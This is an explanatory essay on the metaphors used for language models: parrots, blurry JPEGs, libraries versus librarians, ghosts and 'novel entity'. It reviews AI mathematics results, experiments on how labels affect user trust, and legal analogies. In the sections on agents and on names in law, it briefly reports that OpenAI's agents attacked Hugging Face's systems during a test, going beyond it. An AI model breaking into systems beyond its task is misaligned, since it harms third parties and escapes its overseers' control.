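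In the comparison with markets, writers correspond to traders and the model's probabilities to prices. The two share a causal structure, in which many people contribute, a fixed procedure condenses their contributions, and strangers act on the result without knowing where it came from. The timing differs, because prices change with every trade while a model's weights stay fixed until the next version. A price is also a single number that is the same for everybody, whereas a chatbot replies in sentences and says "I".

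Farrell and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that perceive and act on a changing world, revise their models of it as evidence arrives, and set themselves new goals. They argue that language models only sample text and have no conception of truth, and that more data and computing power will not make them agents. They say people see agents in them anyway because people have always passed on information through stories about invented characters, and they describe chatbots as "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit".

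Farrell and colleagues take markets and bureaucracies as evidence that something can process information on a vast scale without being an agent. Stross drew the opposite conclusion from similar institutions when he called corporations slow AIs. Both sides can agree on every fact about how a bureaucracy works, so the comparison cannot settle who is right unless they also agree on what an agent is.

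According to Shalizi, a summary of old text can produce new text because models write by formula, as people often do. The best-studied human case is oral epic. Milman Parry and Albert Lord found that singers in Yugoslavia composed long poems during the performance, using stock phrases that fitted the metre, rather than reciting them from memory. Each performance was new, though most of its parts were old. In *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, Farrell compares a language model to the storytelling tradition, whereas *An Annotated Reading of ‘The Singer of Tales’ in the LLM Era* (2025) compares it to the singer, who, unlike a tradition, has a mind.

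If this account is right, models should do worst on rare or new cases, because training rewards good average performance. Their owners would want writers' work cheaply, while writers would want cheap distribution, as happened with publishers. Culture may become more uniform, as Max Weber feared it would under bureaucracy, or people may meet more unfamiliar views, as John Stuart Mill hoped they would through trade. Farrell and colleagues also point out that it took sustained effort to create institutions, such as peer review for print and deposit insurance for banks, that limited the harms of earlier technologies.

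Most of these expectations could come true even if the models were agents, so they do little to show that the models aren't. Farrell and Shalizi say they are neither testing their view against its rivals nor trying to predict the future. But the account clearly implies that scaling up today's designs won't produce a system that sets its own goals and checks its beliefs against the world.

### Parrots, blurry pictures and bags of words

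In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a language model joins pieces of language by probability without reference to meaning, much as a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain an earlier argument by Bender and Alexander Koller for the same conclusion. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn those intentions, because it never perceives the things speakers are talking about.

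Someone who accepts the parrot comparison should expect fluent text that repeats the prejudices of its sources and is produced without regard for truth. The comparison implies that models don't understand, but it sets no limit on what they can do, since a model could pass every exam and still intend nothing. People often use the phrase to make a stronger claim. The literary scholar Ted Underwood describes critics who dismissed the models as "parrots" that feign intelligence by learning a huge repertoire of templates. A model that solved a problem no template fitted would refute this stronger claim but not Bender's.

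In 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG" of the web. A JPEG file saves space by throwing away detail, and the software that opens it fills the gaps with plausible pixels. A chatbot that has kept the gist of the web but lost the wording should likewise fill gaps with plausible inventions and fail at tasks that need exactness the compression didn't preserve. Chiang's example was arithmetic with large numbers.

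Chiang also proposed a test. Repeatedly saving a JPEG makes it worse, so a company's willingness to train a new model on an older model's text would be a sign that the text was good. Companies now do this routinely, as DeepSeek did with its expert models. They usually filter the text first, but by Chiang's test some of it is better than a blurry copy.

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni offered "bag of words" in 2025, mainly to stop people from treating a chatbot as a person with motives. He imagines a bag that holds nearly everything people have written online and returns the words most relevant to a question. The phrase has an older technical meaning, a list of the words in a text without their order, which doesn't describe language models because they use word order. Mastroianni suggests guessing whether AI will improve at a task by asking whether developers can fill the bag with examples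 of it. If the comparison holds, a model can't give a good answer to a question when nobody has written anything relevant. The comparison is hard to apply to models that train on their own successful attempts, because those models produce some of what goes into the bag.

*An Annotated Reading of ‘The Singer of Tales’ in the LLM Era* objects that a blurry JPEG is not a mechanism for generating language and that the parrot is too imprecise a mechanism to be useful. Both objections seem right. Each image fits some failures well, but neither explains how a model generates its next word.

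### New mathematics as a hard case

A solution to an open mathematical problem would be hard for any of these accounts to explain, because nobody has yet written down the answer. But it can be difficult to know whether a solution is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of Erdős problems, did not know about. Finding them was useful, but the solutions were not new. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

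The results of 2026 are different. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats this result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results that it said solved long-standing open problems or made substantial progress on them. Bloom, who had rejected the earlier claim, called the ten "big news" and rated them above the May result.

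OpenAI had proofs of the ten results checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original problem or whether the result matters, so mathematicians still have to judge both. SiliconANGLE reported in early August that none of the ten had been peer-reviewed. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts.

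In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that results without them could contain errors. Anyone with the files can rerun a Lean proof, so accepting those results requires less trust in OpenAI, but independent mathematicians will need a long time to read so many papers. When a company publishes only its successes, outsiders also don't know how many attempts failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* similarly complains that the most impressive results come from companies that have disclosed little about their experiments.

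*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) was designed to fill that gap. It uses 68 of the 652 open problems in Bloom's database, chosen for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 to spend and 72 hours of working time, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, solved two problems (3 per cent). Writing a proof in Lean itself takes considerable work, so a model could find the right idea and still score nothing.

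These are the best-checked results, because Epoch AI ran the tests under fixed conditions, Lean verified the proofs and the code is public. Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including any that people solved without AI. All the solutions appeared after June 2026, the latest date in any tested model's published training data, so none of the models could have learned them in training. But an older proof could have been overlooked, as the GPT-5 episode showed.

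A library that could only return what people had put into it could not do this. The natural reply is that a library with a way of combining its contents, searching the combinations and checking the results can produce something new. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a small probability p of being correct, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

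1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, 3,000 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof. A person checking by hand would have to find about three correct proofs among nearly 3,000 wrong ones, but the proof checker Lean can reject the wrong ones automatically. With automatic checking, a very unreliable generator can therefore become a reliable source of proofs.

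Working mathematicians' experience fits this picture. In the First Proof project, mathematicians gave AI systems ten small problems from their own unpublished research. Panidapu reports in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that the systems solved between six and eight, though nobody officially graded the answers, and that the mathematician Daniel Litt found the solutions among "an enormous amount of garbage". Litt called his essay "Mathematics in the Library of Babel", after Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that holds every possible book and is useless because nobody can find the true ones. Terence Tao says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that the work involves "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks".

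But checking does not explain where p comes from. If p were one in a billion, the chance of any success in 3,000 attempts would be about three in a million. Random text would succeed far less often, so much of the success must come from the model favouring promising steps. Some of this ability comes from the methods in human papers. Some may come from reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for a correct proof that no person wrote. "A store of human text" is therefore too narrow a description of these systems, even though people also wrote Lean and the mathematics it starts from.

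The mathematical results count against the idea that models can only repeat templates, and against the comparison to a bag that only returns what is in it. A long proof with every step correct is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to a blurry picture. The broader cultural account is still consistent with the results. Farrell and colleagues said in 2025 that models might reveal "unprecedented connections" between fields and patterns that no single person could see, though the account holds up partly because they didn't specify how large such a discovery could be. The results don't establish that models are a new kind of mind either, because a search can propose and check proofs without goals or beliefs of its own.

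### The library and the librarian

Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a language model is more like a library, which holds knowledge, or a librarian, who also has beliefs about that knowledge and intends to help. They defend the library view strongly before arguing against it.

If a model has no beliefs or intentions, its words can only get their meaning from people who have them. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biographer did, even if the copier ran by accident. The meaning of a new sentence is harder to explain because there is no original. A program that drew words at random from a pile of books might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think that string would mean nothing as a whole, like letters the wind happened to form in sand.

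Lederman and Mahowald then imagine a program that takes a real sentence and swaps the name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, but it means something, because the program reliably preserves the structure of a human sentence. Grammar alone doesn't make a sentence meaningful, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. They argue that language models preserve intelligibility, since models trained on sensible text produce sensible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. New sentences can therefore inherit their meaning from people, so the library view can explain them.

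Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a name for them and give true facts under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the reference could not have come from the training text. In their second example, the things named are also new. A model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts.

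Defenders of the library analogy could look elsewhere for the missing human intention. It might come from the people who rated the model's answers, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models trained without such ratings could do the task too. It might come from the developers, just as a thermometer's maker intends every reading to stand for a temperature, even one that nobody has thought of. But Lederman and Mahowald find it odd that a name would then mean something in a model built as a chatbot and nothing in an identical model built to measure sentence probabilities. The user's intention won't always be available, since a machine could generate the same prompt by chance. They find the reader's intention the most promising source, but a reader can also understand a sentence formed in sand by the wind, even though nobody meant anything by it.

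They suggest it is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They connect this with interpretationism, a family of theories associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On these theories, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Gravity already explains why an apple falls, so saying that the apple wants to fall adds nothing. But saying that a person wants coffee explains their trip to the café far more simply than a description of their cells would, and it also predicts what they'll do if the café is shut.

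The argument works even if you are unsure about interpretationism. Suppose you give the theory a 30 per cent chance of being right. Suppose also that the invented names would raise your confidence that models have intentions from 20 to 70 per cent if the theory is right, and leave it at 5 per cent if the theory is wrong. Your overall confidence then rises from about 10 per cent (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) to about 25 per cent (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05). Lederman and Mahowald add that rabbits and spiders also have beliefs and desires, so a librarian in their sense need not be very clever.

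They acknowledge that their evidence is thin. They give one reply from one model and assume that models can do the picture task reliably. A further check, suggested by the game of 20 questions, would be to stop the conversation before the answer and have the model reveal Marion Starlight's identity many times. Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died with Robespierre. If the model sometimes named him, it probably had not settled on a particular person when it invented the name Marion Starlight, and its behaviour would look more like a continuation of a familiar kind of riddle.

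### Agents that act over long periods

Unlike a library, which does nothing until somebody consults it, an agent can work for days towards a goal it received once. In the Epoch AI tests, a model had up to 72 hours to work on a problem, running code as it went. An agent that runs a program, sees it fail and changes its plan is acting on the world and responding to evidence, at least within its context. These are two of the abilities that Farrell and colleagues said distinguish agents from large models.

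In 2025 they saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not discover truths for itself, but they thought existing systems were very far from doing so. In a post that August, quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell admitted that the models had improved. But he noted that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking less about human-level general AI, though an executive's choice of words is weak evidence of what the systems can do.

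Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is mostly about bureaucracy, but it contains a partial reply. They point out that using an optimising procedure to adjust a model's weights in training doesn't make the finished model an optimiser. They also cite a study by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, which found that models increasingly become "hot messes" as they continue to reason. Repeated failures suggest that an agent has a goal if they come from pursuing the same wrong aim, but unrelated failures look more like noise.

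The Hugging Face incident, which happened after the essay appeared, looks less like noise, because hundreds of agents worked on the same attack. The comparison with bureaucracies fits it better than the one with libraries, since organisations also do things that none of their members chose. But people do a bureaucracy's work, and in this incident they had only set the evaluation and built the software that kept the agents running.

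*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits. The term describes a coding agent well without implying human motives or moral responsibility. To accept it, Farrell and colleagues would have to give up the claim that today's systems are no more agents than a card catalogue is, but they could keep most of what they say about writers, owners and institutions.

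### What both views accept

Karpathy, who calls models ghosts, and Farrell and colleagues, who call them lossy summaries, describe pretraining in almost the same way. Both descriptions imply that anyone who wants to understand a model should start with what people wrote. Neither expects a model to have an animal's drives, and both think its fluent language leads people to assume too much about what produced it.

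They also agree that the inside of a model may be hard to describe in human terms. Farrell and Shalizi write that some of the summaries a network uses internally may be "orthogonal to any human concept", which is close to what Pierucci and colleagues mean by a xeno-representation. Farrell and Shalizi do not see this as a sign of an alien mind, but they expect it to cause the same kind of trouble as grain grades did in Chicago, where farmers knew they were losing money but could not say exactly how.

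## Names and their effect on what people expect

The names "ghost", "alien" and "library" began as reasoned comparisons, but many people hear only the names, which can still change what they expect of a language model. Computer scientists have known about this problem for half a century. The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce, and then fooled themselves with the names.

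### Wishful names

McDermott gave the example of a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The computer would run the program the same way under any other label, but people who read the code may believe that the program understands something. McDermott thought the programmer was the most likely to be misled. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics" and proposed renaming the loop G0034, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

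The same substitution works on stored knowledge. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* describes McDermott's example of a program that links the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the stored fact becomes "happiness is a G1073", which looks much less impressive. Renaming the label removes nothing from the program, so whatever seems to be missing was only in the reader's head. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a summary that borrows McDermott's title, Ireson-Paine says McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself.

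In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) extended the warning to the names of tests that researchers use, such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs outscored people on them, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell objected that the tests covered only narrow versions of the abilities they were named for, and that programs could often do well by picking up statistical shortcuts. Language models have since become far better at working with unfamiliar texts, so the names are closer to the truth than they were in 2021. At the time, though, the names were poor evidence of what programs could do, and the headline writers had relied on them.

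Some of these words are harmless shorthand. Mitchell quotes David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, as saying that the program thought it would win, but only towards the end of a match. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning, so replacing "thought it would win" with "estimated a high chance of winning" loses little. It is harder to translate an IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson system could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. A computer might process the texts that quickly, but most listeners would take "read" to include understanding them.

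A dismissive name can beg the question too. Someone might say that a model is only a parrot, so it can't have found a new proof. McDermott's substitution replaces "parrot" with a meaningless label, "G0034", and the speaker then has to give a reason why a G0034 can't find proofs.

### What a good name has to do

McDermott's neutral labels suit programmers, who can read the code to see what G0034 does. Users of a language model can't do that. They will form expectations anyway, probably by treating the model as a person, and a neutral name won't change those expectations.

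A useful name should therefore stop people from drawing a false conclusion. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at Texas A&M University in May 2023, when a teacher pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT wrongly answered that it had, as it also does with famous passages from *Crime and Punishment*. The teacher failed the students, and several could not graduate. He was reasoning as if he had asked a person, who would usually remember writing an essay. ChatGPT had no access to what it had written for other users and no method for recognising machine-written text.

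A name should also suggest something true that people would not have thought of. "Not a person" might have kept the teacher from believing ChatGPT when it claimed to have written the essays he pasted in, but it would not have helped him see what to do instead. "Improviser" suggests that the chatbot gives whatever answer fits the conversation. If he had thought of it that way, he might have pasted in an essay of his own to see whether ChatGPT claimed that too.

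The name also has to stay usable as the systems change. "Large language model" described systems that handled only text, but many such systems now also take in pictures and sound. "Chatbot" is a poor fit for an agent that works on a proof for three days without talking to anyone. Specific names tend to go out of date sooner because they create more expectations that changes to the systems can make wrong. Vaguer names last longer but give people less idea of what to expect.

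No single name is likely to do all of this well. Gupta and colleagues cite an example from Lukeš, who writes about metaphor in teaching. Comparing electric current to flowing water helps students picture it, but some then wonder how the water gets inside the wire. Lukeš suggests adding a second comparison where the first one fails. Gupta and colleagues recommend discussing several metaphors for AI in class. Their evidence is limited to their own reflections, since the four of them answered seven questions about each metaphor and compared notes. It doesn't show that discussing the metaphors in class changes what students expect.

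### Seven proposed names

Some names for language models are closer to slogans than Karpathy's "ghost" or the "simulacrum" of janus and Shanahan, which both come with long arguments. Shanahan has also called the models "exotic mind-like entities", which leaves open whether they have minds. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed "digital species" in a 2024 TED talk, though he asked the audience not to take it too literally. In 2019, Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, had proposed a name that plays down any likeness to a living thing or a mind, SALAMI, which stands for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences.

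In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he doubted current AI tools were close to genuine general intelligence, but that they were beginning to show "artificial general cleverness", the ability to solve many kinds of complex problems by rather ad hoc methods. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and calls Claude a "novel entity".

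| Name | Author | Inference invited | Inference blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | Karpathy | The model echoes what people have written | It has an animal's drives, such as hunger or fear |
| Simulacrum | janus, Shanahan | The user is talking to one of many possible characters | The network believes and wants what the character does |
| Exotic mind-like entity | Shanahan | Some words for minds may apply, perhaps in a changed sense | It must be either a human-like mind or nothing like a mind |
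| Digital species | Suleyman | AI systems will live alongside people as companions and keep developing | AI is one more tool |
| SALAMI | Quintarelli | The system is a set of techniques that people chose | It has feelings, a personality or a self |
| Artificial general cleverness | Tao | It will solve many hard problems, often by tricks and sometimes wrongly | Solving hard problems shows deep understanding |
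| Novel entity | Anthropic | Each question about Claude's nature needs a fresh look | Claude must be like a human or a robot from fiction |

Quintarelli's SALAMI is a joke version of McDermott's test. He asked whether a SALAMI could have emotions and whether anyone could fall in love with one. Both questions sound absurd only because salami is a sausage, which has no bearing on the software. The joke would discourage true conclusions just as easily. "Could a SALAMI break into another company's computers?" sounds equally silly, but OpenAI's agents did that in July 2026.

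The name "digital species" might lead a listener to expect AI systems to reproduce, vary and compete as organisms do in nature, without anyone deciding which should survive. At present, companies decide which models to train, copy and retire. Suleyman, who had earlier used the name, argued in August 2025 that companies should build AI for people and not build it to be a person, but the name makes that advice harder to follow.

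The name "ghost" discourages the expectation Karpathy most wanted to discourage. But ghosts in stories are usually dead people who remember their lives and have unfinished business, so someone who doesn't know Karpathy's argument could easily conclude that a language model remembers people and wants something from them. The name also becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training, because human documents then shape the model less.

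Tao's phrase is most useful to someone deciding how far to rely on an answer. It should lead them to expect both brilliant and bad solutions from the same system, and to check both. It would be little help to a user whose chatbot had just declared its love for them. "Simulacrum" is better there, though most people would need the word explained.

"Novel entity" is the name least likely to prove false, but it also tells people the least. Unusually, Anthropic addresses it to the model as well as to the public. The company uses the constitution in training, which encourages Claude not to assume that its existence resembles a human's or matches old stories about AI. If models learn from text what an AI character is like, as the persona selection model holds, a name in the training text could change the model it refers to. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on documents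 that differ only in the "novel entity" passage and compare what the copies write about themselves.

### What labels do to users

Most people already have some picture of AI before anyone offers them a name. *From tools to thieves* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, and used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over that period, the scores for human-likeness rose by 34 per cent and those for warmth by 41 per cent. The metaphors and scores together accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in how much people said they trusted AI, and 18 per cent of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. The survey can't show whether seeing AI as a friend leads people to trust it or trusting it leads them to call it a friend. It also did not measure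 whether anyone's picture of AI was accurate.

To find out whether a name changes people's reactions, experimenters have to decide who hears which name. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with 140 people who planned a trip from Montreal with the help of a travel chatbot. Before the chat, four groups read that the bot resembled a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive, and a fifth group read no comparison. The chatbot was actually one of five trained customer-support workers, who did not know what each participant had read.

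People who had read about the toddler or the teenager expected the bot to be less usable, rating it 2.4 out of 5 in advance, compared with 3.1 in the executive and professional groups. After using it, they rated it higher than those groups did (4.0 against 3.6) and were more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42). People used much the same kinds of words in their conversations across the groups, so Khadpe and colleagues attribute the gap to the contrast between what people expected and what they got.

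The bot described as a toddler did best again in a second experiment with 120 people, where willingness to continue using it was 4.42, compared with 3.35 for the bot described as a trained professional. But low expectations also discourage people from trying a bot. When 80 other people read a description without using the bot, those who read about a competent one were much more eager to try it than those who read about a less competent one (2.95 compared with 1.5).

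"Toddler" was the least accurate of these labels, because experienced professionals were doing the bot's work, yet it produced the most satisfied users. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a name helps people understand a system. Khadpe and colleagues measured expectations, ratings and intended use, but not trust or accuracy. Users might also have reacted very differently to a bot that really performed like a toddler, because it would not have exceeded their expectations.

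Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to change people's beliefs about a chatbot's motives instead of its competence. In their experiment, published in 2023 in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 310 people talked to a chatbot presented as a mental-health companion after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. The chatbot ran on GPT-3 for some people and on simple fixed rules for others. People who believed the chatbot cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, and the effect was stronger with GPT-3. Fewer than half of those who had read that it was manipulative came to see it that way. The experiment measured stated trust but did not establish whether that trust was deserved.

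*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment on both beliefs and behaviour. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge watched one of three videos or none. The videos, each under five minutes long, presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and were otherwise as similar as possible. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

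The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings for thinking abilities rose from 4.47 to 5.00 and those for emotional abilities from 1.62 to 2.15, while ratings for bodily ones, such as feeling tired, barely changed. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so people were also inferring capacities it had not mentioned. Although people who watched the companion video attributed more of a mind to the model, they trusted its answers less than those who watched the tool video, at 4.31 against 4.77.

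In a 2025 experiment with 410 people, Clara Colombatto and colleagues found that participants who thought a language model was intelligent took more of its advice. Those who thought it had feelings and other experiences took, if anything, slightly less. The term "human-like" therefore covers at least two beliefs that can affect trust in opposite ways.

Chen and colleagues followed up in August 2025 with 604 people. Each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction, such as that people could scuba dive at a sunken city but that diving there was banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, and the video they had watched made no reliable difference overall. But when Theta's answer contained a contradiction, people who had watched the machine video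 agreed with it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent across all participants.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the machine video may make people more vigilant, but agreeing less often is not the same as being right more often. Suppose a share c of the answers are correct, and a user accepts a share a of them, whether or not they are correct. On a question with two options, the user's accuracy is:

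accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − a)

Half of the self-contradictory answers in the experiment were correct (c = 0.5). Accuracy is then 50 per cent whatever a is, because users lose as much by rejecting correct answers as they gain by rejecting wrong ones. If only a fifth of such answers were correct, lowering a from 62 to 57 per cent would raise accuracy from about 43 to 46 per cent. The benefit of a name that makes people sceptical therefore depends on whether what makes them suspicious is really a sign of error. Chen and colleagues also recorded accuracy, but they mainly compared the videos on agreement.

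Working with Theta also weakened the effect of the labels. Participants who watched the companion video and then worked with Theta rated its thinking abilities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who only watched the video. Theta was unusually unreliable, so a better model might have had the opposite effect. All these experiments were short, whereas people hear many conflicting names for AI over several years.

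The experimenters used everyday words such as "toddler", "tool" and "companion". They did not compare "ghost" with "simulacrum" or "digital species", so their results show that names can change beliefs and ratings, but not which names in the table would help. The three-video design would suit such a comparison well.

### Names in law and policy

Legislators and judges use analogies too. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI and describes five stages at which they can matter. Analogies can influence how people develop a technology, how academics study its effects, what reaches the policy agenda, how policymakers argue about it, and how legislatures and courts respond.

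Analogies are especially influential in law because a judge with a new kind of case usually looks for an old one that resembles it. Products, employees and animals fall under different rules, so the comparison a judge accepts also determines which rules apply. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and found that each comparison misrepresents something legally important.

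A company may try to use such a comparison to avoid blame. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to compensate him.

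Critics see a similar danger in words like "alien" and "creature". An alien comes from somewhere else and a creature acts on its own, so both words draw attention away from the company that chose the training data and released the model. In 2022 Emily Tucker, of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, announced that the centre would stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Its staff would instead describe what each technology does, name the companies responsible and attribute actions to people. Freire and colleagues point out that even ordinary grammar can present a model as a speaker, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", though they doubt that grammar alone makes people see a mind.

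Jack Clark of Anthropic defended the word "creature" in an October 2025 speech, which he published in his newsletter. He recalled that as a child he saw shapes in his dark bedroom, then turned on the light and found they were only things like clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find real creatures, and those who insist they are seeing a pile of clothes will be badly prepared. On responsibility, he said people had made the creature themselves, and he urged the public to press AI companies to share what they know. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it.

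Clark's reply is more convincing for "creature" than for "alien". In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if they took every care. Calling a model a creature could therefore make its owner more responsible, as long as people remember that it has an owner. Aliens in first-contact stories have no owner, so calling a model an alien makes AI companies sound like bystanders.

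The critics' vocabulary has a gap too. "OpenAI attacked Hugging Face" would suggest that someone at the company had ordered the attack. "AI agents attacked Hugging Face" leaves the company out. "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running" is more accurate, because it states the company's part and makes clear that the agents went beyond the test. A writer can do the same with any name in the table by saying whose ghost or simulacrum it is.

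### People who see themselves as language models

People can also apply the vocabulary of language models to themselves. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) coined the term "LLMorphism" for the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. LLMorphism is a special case of mechanomorphism, an older term for attributing machine-like properties to things that are not machines. Freire and colleagues also argue that seeing human qualities in machines can lead people to see humans as machine-like.

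In Gentner's terms, the language model becomes the source of the analogy and the human mind the target. Capraro expects this to happen in two ways. People will notice that models and humans produce similar language and infer that humans work the way models do. Words such as "prompting", "training data" and "hallucination" will also become common enough for people to describe their own thoughts with them, as earlier generations did with words from machinery and computers.

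The inference is invalid because two systems can produce similar sentences in different ways, just as Claude reached the right sum by a method that schools don't teach. Capraro accepts some comparisons between people and models, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. Shalizi claims only that models and oral poets share a formulaic method of composition. It would be LLMorphism to conclude that the poets' grief or sense of obligation was also a matter of predicting the next word.

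Capraro worries most about what institutions might do with the idea. An employer who sees staff as producers of text may think it natural to replace them, and a teacher may accept a fluent answer as proof of understanding. A doctor might pay too much attention to what patients say and too little to how they look. A patient who describes their symptoms clearly could then seem healthier than they are, while one who speaks the doctor's language badly could seem either healthier or sicker than they are.

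Capraro presents no data of his own for these claims. He describes the consequences as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. Using language models could strengthen or weaken the belief, because frequent users might pick up the vocabulary or might learn how different the systems are from people. He proposes a questionnaire to measure the belief, and experiments that would expose some people to language models and then examine how they describe human thinking.

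McDermott's warning also applies to "LLMorphism", because Capraro's definition already includes the word "biased". Someone who agrees that people often predict the next word in a conversation may be right, since listeners do anticipate what a speaker will say. A questionnaire would have to distinguish that person from one who thinks understanding and judgement are nothing more than prediction, or researchers could count a correct belief about language as evidence of bias.

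## Testing the analogies against model behaviour

Analogies and names lead people to expect certain behaviour from language models, and researchers have now measured some of it. Few of the predictions were made before the results and could also help decide between analogies. The best candidate is older than Karpathy's ghost analogy, but it also infers a model's traits from its training.

### Common words and rare words

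In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked how people could evaluate "a new type of intelligence" on its own terms. They took their method from biology. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has a better memory for places than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds. One could have guessed this from the birds' feeding habits alone. For language models, McCoy and colleagues looked at the task of predicting the next word of internet text, known as autoregression. They left post-training for later work because they assumed that pre-training, the longer stage, shapes a model more.

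"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and, to a lesser extent, better when the input is likely. The predictions apply even to tasks with one exact answer, where likelihood should make no difference. A person who can multiply by 9/5 and add 32 can also multiply by 7/5 and add 31. GPT-4 did the first calculation correctly for 328 but got the second wrong. The first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears all over the internet, while the second has no particular use.

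The main example is the shift cipher, in which the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places, known as rot-13, turns "stay here" into "fgnl urer". Puzzle forums use rot-13 to hide hints, so it's about 60 times as common online as a shift of two. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both decoded rot-13 much better than a shift of two.

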